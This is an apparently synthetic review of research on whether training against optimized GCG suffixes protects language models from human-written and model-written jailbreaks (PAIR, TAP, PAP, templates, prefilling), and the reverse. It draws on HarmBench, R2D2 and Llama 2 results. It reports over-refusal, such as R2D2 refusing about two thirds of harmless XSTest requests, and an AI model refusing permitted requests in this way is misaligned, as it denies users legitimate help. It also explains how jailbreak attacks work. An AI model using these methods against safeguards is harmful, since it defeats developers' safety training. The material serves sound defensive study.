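# Does training against optimized suffixes protect language models from human-written jailbreaks, and the reverse?

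## The two kinds of jailbreak and how transfer between them is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Language models first learn to write from enormous collections of text, some of it dangerous or vile, and after this stage they can produce similar text themselves. Developers therefore gather harmful requests, often by having people attack the model on purpose ("red teaming"), and train the model further until it refuses such requests.

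Refusal training works fairly well on harmful requests stated plainly, but less well on disguised ones. Research focuses mostly on two kinds of disguise. An optimized suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), usually unreadable, that a search program finds and the attacker adds after the request. A semantic jailbreak uses ordinary language, such as a role for the model to play, a story whose plot requires the forbidden recipe, or an appeal to the requester's good reasons. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) call the first kind token-level and the second prompt-level in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

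Developers tend to train against whatever attacks they can produce in bulk, while an attacker is free to use anything that still works. Hence the interest in transfer: a fall in the success of one family of attacks after training that contained only another family. (The word has a second use in this literature, for a prompt that someone finds on one model and that also works on a different one. Some attack names below carry that sense.)

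### How a program finds a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a block of tokens, the suffix, after it. GCG chooses these tokens to make the model open its reply with a short affirmative sentence that begins with "Sure, here is" and repeats the request, because a model that has started this way tends to carry on. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target, since many different answers would do and each fits only one request. The target sentence repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise produce a bare "Sure" by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

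In symbols, let $x_{1:n}$ be the whole prompt, $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ the desired opening of $H$ tokens, $\mathcal{I}$ the positions that the suffix occupies, and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. GCG looks for the suffix that solves

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \; -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right),$$

which is the suffix that makes the affirmative opening most probable.

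Tokens are discrete, so GCG cannot adjust one slightly, and testing every possible replacement would take far too long. Instead, it uses the model's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each token) to estimate roughly which single-token replacements might lower the loss. It tests a random batch of the promising ones by running the model on each, keeps the best and repeats the process. The objective does not reward legibility, and the resulting suffixes are usually unreadable. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, describe them as unintelligible and opaque, and note that many later suffix attacks keep GCG's general method but change its objective, prompt format or search.

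GCG needs the model's weights, so nobody outside the company that built a closed model can run it directly on that model, although an attacker can optimize one suffix against several open models and then try it on a closed one. GCG is also slow. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds with 512 candidates each, which is about 256,000 evaluations for a single harmful behaviour.

### Readable attacks and their authors

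The oldest semantic jailbreaks are human-written templates. A person writes a prompt, typically one that gives the model a persona with no rules, and leaves a slot for any harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used a fixed set of such templates that people had circulated online, in the style of the "Do Anything Now" prompts. The text of each template stays the same whichever model receives it.

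PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), designed by Chao and colleagues, uses a second language model to write jailbreak prompts. This attacker model receives the harmful goal and instructions built around one of three approaches: logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, or role-play. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge (another program) decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, and writes a new prompt. The attacker model keeps the full history of attempts, but the target receives only the current prompt. The standard configuration runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so PAIR queries the target at most 90 times per behaviour. It does not need access to the target's weights.

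TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR. In the version described in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker model writes several variations at each step, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the next step starts from the best-scoring variations that remain. PAIR corresponds to a single branch of this tree. Much of TAP's success comes from branching. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, success dropped from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation per step. Without pruning, TAP succeeded nearly as often but needed about twice as many queries.

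In PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), a language model also writes the prompts, but without feedback. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, built a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, and a model rewrites the harmful request using one technique at a time. Evaluations commonly use the five most effective techniques. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), for example, turned 200 harmful requests into 1,000 prompts, one for each pairing of request and technique.

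AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) falls between the two kinds of jailbreak. It starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them against the target model with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidates and keeps the successful ones. The resulting prompts are optimized but still readable. Their success rate varies widely between models. Mazeika and colleagues measured 66.0% on Vicuna 7B and 0.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat, both small open models.

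| Attack | Readable? | Who or what writes it | Adapts to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | Gradient-guided search | Yes |
| Human-written templates | Yes | People | No |
| PAIR | Yes | Attacker language model | Yes, from the target's replies |
| TAP | Yes | Attacker language model, several drafts at a time | Yes, from the target's replies |
| PAP | Yes | Language model with a named persuasion technique | No |
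| AutoDAN | Yes | People, then a genetic algorithm | Yes |

### Three properties that get mixed up

As the table shows, GCG and the human templates differ in whether the prompt is readable, whether a person wrote it, and whether someone re-optimized it against the defended model. The labels "machine attack" and "human attack" don't separate these three properties. If a suffix-trained model blocks GCG but not a template, or the reverse, the cause might be the readability of the text, or it might be that only one of the attacks could be adapted to the defended model.

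HarmBench shows how much adapting an attack to its target can matter, because Mazeika and colleagues also ran a version of GCG with suffixes optimized on a fixed group of four smaller models. On Llama 2 70B Chat, which was not in the group, GCG succeeded 37.5% of the time when it searched on that model directly and 22.1% with the transferred suffixes. Both sets of suffixes were machine-made and unreadable. For TAP, the adaptive version averaged 45.2% across models, while prompts carried over from an attack on GPT-4 averaged 48.3%. However, the search that produced the carried-over prompts used GPT-4 as judge, and the adaptive runs used a weaker open model, so the two versions differed in more than adaptation and the result is little evidence that adapting hurts.

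Some human-written jailbreaks are fixed templates, but a skilled person can also read each refusal and rewrite the prompt. PAIR and TAP are therefore often more informative than templates for testing transfer to or from GCG, because they adapt as GCG does but produce readable prompts.

### Adversarial training and the set of allowed attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it responds safely to them. Its usual mathematical form comes from image recognition, where Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization inside another. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, carry the formula over to language models:

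$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\max_{\hat{x}\in N(x)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\left(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y\right)\right]$$

Let $x$ be a harmful request and $y$ the response that the model ought to give. The attacker replaces $x$ with the $\hat{x}$ in the set $N(x)$ on which the model $f_\theta$ does worst. The developer then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on these worst cases over the data $D$. For a chatbot, the loss has to make the harmful reply less probable and a refusal more probable. Developers also train on ordinary conversation so that the model stays useful.

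Everything that distinguishes one attack family from another sits in $N(x)$. Dékány and colleagues give three choices:

- $x \oplus \mathcal{V}^k$, the request followed by any $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. This is the suffix family.
- $R(x)$, all rephrasings of the request. PAIR, TAP, PAP and AutoDAN search here.
- $B_p(x, \epsilon)$, all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the request in the model's embedding space, where each token is a list of numbers. Most of these points correspond to no text at all.

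The suffix set contains every string of $k$ tokens, including readable ones, so a model that resisted all of them would also resist a persuasive paragraph of that length placed after the request. But any search explores only a tiny fraction of the set. GCG finds strings of one peculiar kind, and a model trained against GCG (R2D2, in HarmBench, is the main example) sees only that kind of suffix in training. We can't tell from the formula whether its protection extends to other kinds.

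Intuitions from image recognition are of limited help here. In image recognition, the attacker usually makes a small, bounded change that doesn't alter the picture's meaning, and training makes the model's output smoother so that small changes stop affecting it. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an attack on a chatbot has no such bound, because the attacker can use any input that draws out the harmful output. Training therefore has to restrict what the model will produce across an unbounded space of inputs.

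### HarmBench and the attack success rate

Many comparisons in this field use HarmBench's list of harmful behaviours, which has 400 text behaviours and 110 that involve images. Of the text behaviours, 200 are "standard", meaning short, self-contained requests like those in earlier datasets. Another 100 are "contextual", meaning the request refers to an accompanying background passage, which makes the task more specific and harder to replace with a web search. The last 100 ask for copyrighted text such as book passages or lyrics.

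For an attack $g$ that produces test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for a behaviour $y$, the attack success rate on model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i), y\right).$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, up to $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The overall figure averages over both behaviours and prompts. When an attack has several versions, averaging over prompts makes the defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker can try all of them and needs only one to work. For this reason, Dékány and colleagues report a stricter measure, the share of behaviours on which at least one of several attacks succeeds.

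HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B Chat that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, against 69.9% for the older method of phrase matching. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, followed Zou and colleagues in using phrase matching, which counts an attack as successful whenever the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method counts irrelevant nonsense or a harmless paragraph about something else as a success, and a reply that apologizes and then complies as a failure. The HarmBench classifier counts an earnest attempt as a success even if it is incompetent, such as malware with bugs, but doesn't count a vague reply or a mere discussion of the topic. For copyright, a separate program compares the output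 with the original text and counts only actual reproduction.

That exception affects the overall success rates. GCG succeeded against Vicuna 7B on 90.0% of standard behaviours, 80.0% of contextual ones and 2.0% of copyright ones, or 65.5% overall. The copyright score is probably low more because a small model can't recite books than because it refuses to. The figures for "all behaviours" and "standard behaviours" can therefore differ by about 25 points for the same model and attack.

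Figures from different studies are harder still to compare. Zeng and colleagues reported over 92% success for PAP on Llama 2 7B Chat, while HarmBench reported 2.7% for PAP on the same model. The two studies tested different behaviours and used different judges. HarmBench also could not use the original rewriting model, which was not public. The gap between the two figures is much larger than most of the training effects of interest, so the figures from before and after training need to come from the same study.

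### Reading a fall in success

Attacks start from different levels, and a drop of 20 points means one thing from 90% and another from 25%. Relative reduction puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{relative reduction} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

Where no "before" model exists, a comparable undefended model has to stand in. Here is an invented case, in which a developer trains a model on suffixes only:

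| | ASR before | ASR after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack (in training) | 80% | 4% | 95% |
| Human-written template (not in training) | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Direct request (no attack) | 40% | 10% | 75% |

The template row shows transfer by the plain definition, since success fell by three quarters, from 60 to 15, against an attack that was absent from training. But the last row shows that success with the direct request, which has no jailbreak around it, fell by the same proportion, from 40 to 10. The template therefore multiplied the attacker's chances by 1.5 both before and after training. Most likely, the model got better at refusing harmful requests in general and learned nothing about templates. The distinction may not matter to a user of the model, who sees fewer harmful replies either way, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether suffix training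 teaches a model to resist disguised requests.

In real results, a disguised request can succeed less often than a direct one. Zephyr 7B, an open model trained for helpfulness but not for safety, complied with 83.0% of direct requests for standard behaviours in HarmBench. The human-written templates had almost no effect, raising that to 83.4%. PAP lowered it to 31.1%, perhaps because a persuasive rewrite often turns a blunt request into a milder one and the model then answers the milder one. On GPT-3.5 Turbo (the November 2023 version), direct requests succeeded 35.0% of the time and templates only 2.7%. The model may have learned to treat famous templates as a warning sign, though the figures alone can't confirm it. In all these cases, the success rate of the templates or PAP is weak evidence of how well the model resists a disguise that works.

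Relative reduction is also unreliable when the starting rate is near zero. A fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction but may be noise. Dékány and colleagues tested on 40 behaviours to save computing time, so one changed verdict moves their rate by 2.5 percentage points.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, lowers the success rate of every attack, including attacks the model wasn't trained against, so it can be mistaken for transfer. Dékány and colleagues checked for it with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal. Undefended Zephyr 7B complied with 98.8% of them, while R2D2 complied with 33.6%. A standard knowledge test would have missed this difference, since the two models scored 56.2% and 56.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Attack success rates therefore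 need to be reported with compliance rates on harmless requests, so that readers can tell whether a model recognizes jailbreaks or refuses more requests of every kind.

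## A model trained against suffixes: R2D2 in HarmBench

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench together with a suffix-trained model, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). The attacks in its training were harmful requests with GCG suffixes, with no personas, stories or persuasive rewrites. HarmBench tested R2D2 with fifteen text attacks as well as the direct request, so its results show how far suffix training carried over to readable jailbreaks, at least for one small open model of that time.

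### How R2D2 trains

Adversarial training works best when the attacks are updated as the model changes. A suffix optimized against earlier weights may not work on the current ones, in which case training on it teaches the model little. Jain and colleagues had already trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without updating them during training, and reported negative results. Regenerating the attacks is slow, however. GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) to produce one test case against a model with 7 billion parameters.

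R2D2 avoids this problem by keeping its attacks and improving them a little at a time, a technique from image recognition.

1. Set up a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of a prompt $x_i$, which includes the suffix, and the affirmative sentence $t_i$ that GCG wants the model to produce.
2. Draw 8 cases from the pool at random.
3. Run 5 steps of GCG on each against the current weights. The search resumes from wherever it last left that suffix.
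4. Compute the losses below on the 8 updated prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversation, and update the weights once.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool (36 cases), so that the search starts afresh on them and finds different suffixes.
6. Stop after 500 updates.

Two of the three losses concern the attacks. Write $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the text $t$ after the prompt $x$. The "away" loss is

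$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\right),$$

and it opposes GCG directly. If a suffix has raised the probability of the affirmative sentence to 0.9, the loss is about 2.3. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 0.01, so the model feels almost no pressure from attacks that already fail.

The away loss alone would leave the model free to say anything other than that exact sentence, including the same harmful answer with a different opening. The "toward" loss therefore rewards one fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$:

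$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

A model could minimize the first two losses by refusing everything. The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, discourages this. It is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss (how poorly the model predicts a good reply) on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructional conversations. The developer minimizes the unweighted sum of the three losses.

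Over the run, the model trains on 500 × 8 = 4,000 updated prompts. Each place in the pool comes up about 22 times and gets about 110 GCG steps in total, with resets in between. Running 4,000 searches from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2's training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

Because of this saving, the training suffixes were produced with far less search than the 500 rounds that Chao and colleagues gave each GCG attack. R2D2 still resisted longer searches. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on the finished model, it could not reach a low loss, although it did on Zephyr 7B.

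That could have been a failure of the search, since a model can have uninformative gradients and still be vulnerable. Transferred suffixes help rule this out, because the attacker finds them on other models without R2D2's gradients. They succeeded 61.1% of the time on Zephyr and never on R2D2.

### The results on all behaviours

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, since R2D2 uses Zephyr's training code and both descend from the same base model. The table gives success rates over all 400 text behaviours. (The text of the HarmBench paper puts R2D2's GCG figure at 5.9% and its table puts it at 5.5%. The figures here come from the table.)

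Two of the attacks, Zero-Shot and Stochastic Few-Shot, are new. In Zero-Shot, a language model writes prompts meant to draw out the behaviour, without feedback from the target. Stochastic Few-Shot starts from those prompts, picks the ones that make the target most likely to produce a desired sentence, and shows them to the attacker model as examples for its next attempts. TAP-Transfer uses prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4.

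| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred suffixes | 61.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Zero-Shot | 60.0% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Direct request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 78% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| TAP-Transfer | 69.3% | 54.3% | 22% |
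| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

Each attack's reduction is either at most 30% or at least 77%. R2D2 largely resists suffixes, direct requests and fixed human-written templates. It does much worse when a language model rewords the request, and TAP works almost as well on it as on Zephyr.

By the plain definition, training on suffixes transferred strongly to the templates, which look nothing like suffixes. But the success rate of direct requests fell by nearly the same proportion. Templates succeeded about as often as direct requests on both Zephyr (66.0% against 65.8%) and R2D2 (13.6% against 14.2%). R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse the request itself, which these templates hide poorly.

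TAP gave the attacker almost no advantage on Zephyr, because Zephyr complied with most harmful requests anyway. On R2D2, TAP succeeded more than four times as often as the direct request, and PAIR more than three times as often. R2D2 refuses many more plain requests than Zephyr does, but disguising a request well removes most of that gain.

The likely common feature of the attacks R2D2 resists is that they keep the harmful request word for word. GCG adds its suffix after an unchanged request. Human-written templates have a slot for the request, and AutoDAN starts from such templates. PAIR, TAP and PAP reword the request, so the phrases that R2D2 learned to refuse may be gone.

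Zero-Shot doesn't quite fit, since a language model writes those prompts too and R2D2 resists them well. The attacker model has no refusals to learn from and no persuasion techniques to apply, so it may mostly restate the request just as bluntly. If so, rewording helps an attack only when it makes the request sound less harmful. HarmBench didn't test this, but researchers could do so directly by putting the unaltered request inside one of TAP's stories and checking whether R2D2 still complies.

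### Does adaptation explain the split?

Alternatively, PAIR and TAP may succeed more often than templates because they adjust to R2D2's replies, while a template's wording is fixed. The best way to check this is to look only at the 200 standard behaviours, where R2D2 refuses almost every direct request and any success must come from the attack.

| Attack | Readable? | Tuned on the tested model? | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
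|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Yes | No | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | No | Yes | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG, transferred suffixes | No | No | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Human-written templates | Yes | No | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | Yes | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| Zero-Shot | Yes | No | 79.3% | 1.6% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | Yes | Yes | 77.0% | 47.0% |
| PAP | Yes | No | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| TAP-Transfer | Yes | No | 88.4% | 66.8% |
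| TAP | Yes | Yes | 83.0% | 76.5% |

The TAP-Transfer result shows that an attack does not need to adapt to R2D2 to succeed against it. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, wrote the prompts, with GPT-4 as both target and judge. HarmBench uses the same prompts on every model in the comparison, without adjusting them to R2D2. On R2D2, they succeed for 66.8% of standard behaviours, compared with 1.0% for direct requests.

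Adapting an attack to R2D2 is also not enough to make it succeed. GCG optimizes each suffix against R2D2's weights and succeeds on none of the 200 behaviours. AutoDAN also evolves its prompts against the model, and they are readable, but its success rate is only 10.5%.

PAP, which gets no feedback, shows the same pattern as TAP-Transfer on a smaller scale. Its rewrites succeeded less often than direct requests on Zephyr, but on R2D2 they succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for direct requests.

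Adaptation does help when an attack uses ordinary language. Stochastic Few-Shot starts from Zero-Shot's prompts and succeeds 47.0% of the time on R2D2, compared with 1.6% for Zero-Shot. Some of this gain is probably due to picking the best of many candidates, whereas the Zero-Shot figure averages over several prompts per behaviour. Adaptive TAP beats TAP-Transfer by about 10 points on R2D2, despite having a weaker judge to guide it, but does slightly worse on Zephyr.

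The TAP-Transfer prompts were adapted to GPT-4, so their success against R2D2 could still fit the adaptation account. GPT-4 had extensive safety training, and a prompt that got past its refusals may well get past those of other models. But people also developed the famous templates by trial and error on commercial chatbots, and those fail against R2D2. Unlike the templates, which are reused across requests, TAP fits each prompt to one request. It also rewords the request, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

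The template figure also somewhat understates R2D2's vulnerability, because it is an average over a set of templates. The share of behaviours for which some template works must be at least 5.2% and could be much higher. TAP-Transfer sends R2D2 a single finished prompt for each behaviour, so repeated attempts on R2D2 do not raise its 66.8% success rate.

Classifier errors are unlikely to explain the gap between TAP-Transfer and the direct request. The classifier compares each reply with the original behaviour, so a harmless answer to a softened question should count as a failed attack. It agreed with human labels on 94.5% of the standard-behaviour replies in its validation set.

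### What a suffix does on contextual behaviours

The argument is weaker on the 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a background passage. TAP-Transfer succeeds on 76.8% of them, but R2D2 complies with 48.0% when asked directly, so in many of these cases the attacker did not need to disguise the request. Across all 400 behaviours, R2D2 still complies with 57 direct requests (14.2%), of which 48 are contextual, 7 are copyright and 2 are standard.

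It isn't clear why. In one HarmBench example, the user supplies a voter's personal details and asks for an email persuading her of a false claim about ballot fraud. The harm depends on those details and how someone would use them, and the prompt has little in common with a direct request for bomb instructions. If R2D2 has learned mainly to refuse requests that sound dangerous, it would miss many requests like this one.

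The contextual behaviours are useful for another reason, though. Since R2D2 complies with about half of them by default, there is room for an attack to make things worse for the attacker, and suffixes do:

| Attack on contextual behaviours | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| GCG | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| GCG, transferred suffixes | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| Human-written templates | 88.7% | 36.2% |
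| PAIR | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| TAP | 91.0% | 78.0% |

Adding a suffix optimized on other models lowers R2D2's compliance from 48.0% to zero. The best explanation is that R2D2 treats unreadable text as a reason to refuse. It could have learned this in training, where such text always came with a harmful request and refusing was always correct. If the suffix were simply confusing the model, it should have lowered Zephyr's compliance too, but Zephyr's compliance barely changed.

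R2D2 thus appears to resist GCG partly because it tends to refuse harmful requests in general, and partly because it reacts to strange strings of tokens. The general tendency also protects it against the templates, but the reaction to strange strings doesn't help against TAP or PAIR, whose prompts contain none. The templates also lower attack success on contextual behaviours by about 12 points, so R2D2 may be reacting to their conspicuous style too. HarmBench has no test that would show which feature of a template causes the drop.

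### How much is ordinary refusal?

Comparing R2D2 with Zephyr makes suffix training look better than it is. Zephyr had no safety training, so nearly any training that included refusals would have lowered the attacks' success rates. R2D2 also starts from the base version of Mistral 7B, which only continues text, rather than from Zephyr. It skips the second stage of Zephyr's training, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies.

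HarmBench doesn't include a proper control, which would start from the same base model and use the same three losses but leave the suffixes off the harmful requests. The closest evidence comes from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, in which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained other models with a toward loss and an away loss modelled on R2D2's.

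In one experiment, they gave Llama 3 8B Instruct this refusal training on plain harmful requests, with no attacks included. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9%, while PAIR's rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. Something like R2D2's split therefore appeared in a model trained without suffixes, so the suffixes probably don't account for all of R2D2's resistance to GCG.

They also applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat, which already refused every direct request in their test. There was thus no improvement in plain refusal to be had, and Zephyr's main confound disappears:

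| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | With R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 96% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 63% |

Protection transferred to PAIR much better here than in HarmBench, where the reduction was 18%. Perhaps suffix training does more for a model that has already learned to refuse in varied situations. But the two attacks were equally successful before training, and afterward PAIR succeeded about nine times as often as GCG, so training still protected less against PAIR, though the difference was milder than in HarmBench. The success rates are also low enough for errors by the judge to matter. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from a manual check that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful were false positives.

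The pattern was similar with a different comparison model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which refuses some direct requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that templates succeeded far less often on R2D2 (14.2%) than on Mistral (77.4%), while PAIR succeeded only somewhat less often (59.9% versus 69.5%).

Their test also included prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. R2D2 completed the harmful answer 46.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the Mistral model. R2D2's losses act on whether the reply opens with the affirmative sentence or the refusal. When an attacker supplies the opening, much of the protection is lost.

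In Dékány and colleagues' test, R2D2 refused about two thirds of XSTest's harmless requests, and this general tendency to refuse must explain some of its low compliance with direct requests and templates. Yet it complied with 76.5% of TAP's prompts for standard behaviours, which reword harmful requests. Both results are what one would expect if R2D2's refusals depend largely on whether a request sounds harmful.

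The side effect was much smaller on Llama 2 7B Chat, where compliance with harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones fell from 97.6% to 93.8%. So R2D2's algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a model that refuses most of XSTest, although the two sets of harmless requests differ and nobody in these studies tested both models on both sets.

### Costs, and what Mazeika and colleagues concluded

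R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability and general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and concluded that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness "while preserving general performance". Zephyr scored 7.34, but they considered it unfair to compare R2D2 with Zephyr because Zephyr had an extra stage of DPO training.

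Adversarial training may have lowered R2D2's MT-Bench score by more than half a point. In the circuit-breaker study, Zou and colleagues reported the same 6.0 for R2D2 but 7.60 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a gap of 1.6 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the adversarial losses, because the Mistral model went through different fine-tuning. In the Llama 2 experiment, where the starting model is the right baseline, the score on a single-turn version of MT-Bench fell from 0.633 to 0.569 out of 1.

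Every attack succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr, and Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial training "can confer broad robustness". They noted that the improvement was smaller for PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, which they described as dissimilar to GCG. They suggested that training may have to include several diverse attacks before its protection generalizes.

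Their second conclusion is better supported than the first. Among the open models in HarmBench, only two versions of Llama 2 Chat had a lower average attack success rate than R2D2, but seven of the sixteen methods in that average search for suffixes. Those seven had a mean success rate of 2.7% against R2D2, compared with 54.4% for PAIR, TAP and TAP-Transfer. R2D2 would have looked much less robust if the benchmark had included fewer suffix attacks.

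The phrase "dissimilar to GCG" is also somewhat imprecise. R2D2 resists templates that cast the model as a character without rules, even though these have little in common with GCG's strings of random-looking tokens. Whether an attack keeps or replaces the request's wording predicts R2D2's results better than how closely the attack resembles GCG in appearance or method.

R2D2 already requires a lot of computation, and training on several diverse attacks would require more. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training without attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to improve language models' robustness against various attacks, and gives its computational overhead as a reason to replace GCG with perturbations of the model's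 embeddings, which are much faster to compute.

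## Models trained on human red-team prompts and tested with suffix search

In most safety training, unlike R2D2's, people attack a model in ordinary language and the developer trains on what they wrote. Someone else tries a suffix search later. The best-documented example is Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. GCG appeared the same month, so its suffixes were very unlikely to be in the training data.

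### How Meta used human attacks

The *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes annotators who attacked the model following written instructions. These paired a risk category, such as theft, self-harm or unqualified medical advice, with an "attack vector", meaning a style of asking. The vectors included appeals to authority, false premises, metaphor, role-play, misspellings and languages other than English. Most of these are semantic jailbreaks. Misspelling is the most similar to an optimized suffix, but only loosely resembles one.

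Meta used such prompts in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, an annotator wrote a prompt that might draw out unsafe content, and then wrote the reply that the model should give. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples, because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'.
2. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator wrote a prompt, compared several of the model's replies and picked the safest. Meta trained a safety reward model on these choices to score replies, and then reused the prompts to train the chat model towards replies with higher scores.
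3. In context distillation, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an attack, and trained the model to give the resulting reply without the instruction. It kept the new reply only where the safety reward model preferred it to the original.

Mazeika and colleagues describe this as adversarial training with multiple rounds of manual red teaming. The attacks adapted to the model to some extent, because the annotators saw its replies and Meta collected harder prompts for the second stage. But they adapted only as fast as people could write new prompts, while R2D2 updated its suffixes before every change to the weights.

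Adding safety data made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved and the mean helpfulness score stayed level, although Meta scored the responses with its own reward models. False refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

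### Llama 2 Chat under attack

No version of Llama 2 Chat without the safety training is public, so the table compares Llama 2 7B Chat with Vicuna 7B v1.5, which its developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama 2 weights. It gives Mazeika and colleagues' success rates over all 400 text behaviours and the relative reduction from Vicuna 7B to Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Relative reduction | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat |
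|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 24.3% | 0.8% | 97% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Human-written templates | 39.0% | 0.8% | 98% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| AutoDAN | 66.0% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| PAP | 18.9% | 2.7% | 86% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| PAIR | 53.5% | 9.3% | 83% | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| TAP | 51.0% | 9.3% | 82% | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 32.5% | 50% | 30.0% | 37.5% |

Llama 2 Chat resists jailbreak templates almost completely, but GCG still succeeds about a third of the time. Compared with Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 Chat 13B lowers the success rate of templates by 96% and of GCG by 55%. GCG succeeds most often on the largest model, the 70B.

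Templates raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 24.3% to 39.0% but gave no advantage on Llama 2 7B Chat. Success rates on Llama 2 were too low to reveal small differences, but the model evidently still refuses when someone wraps the request in a persona.

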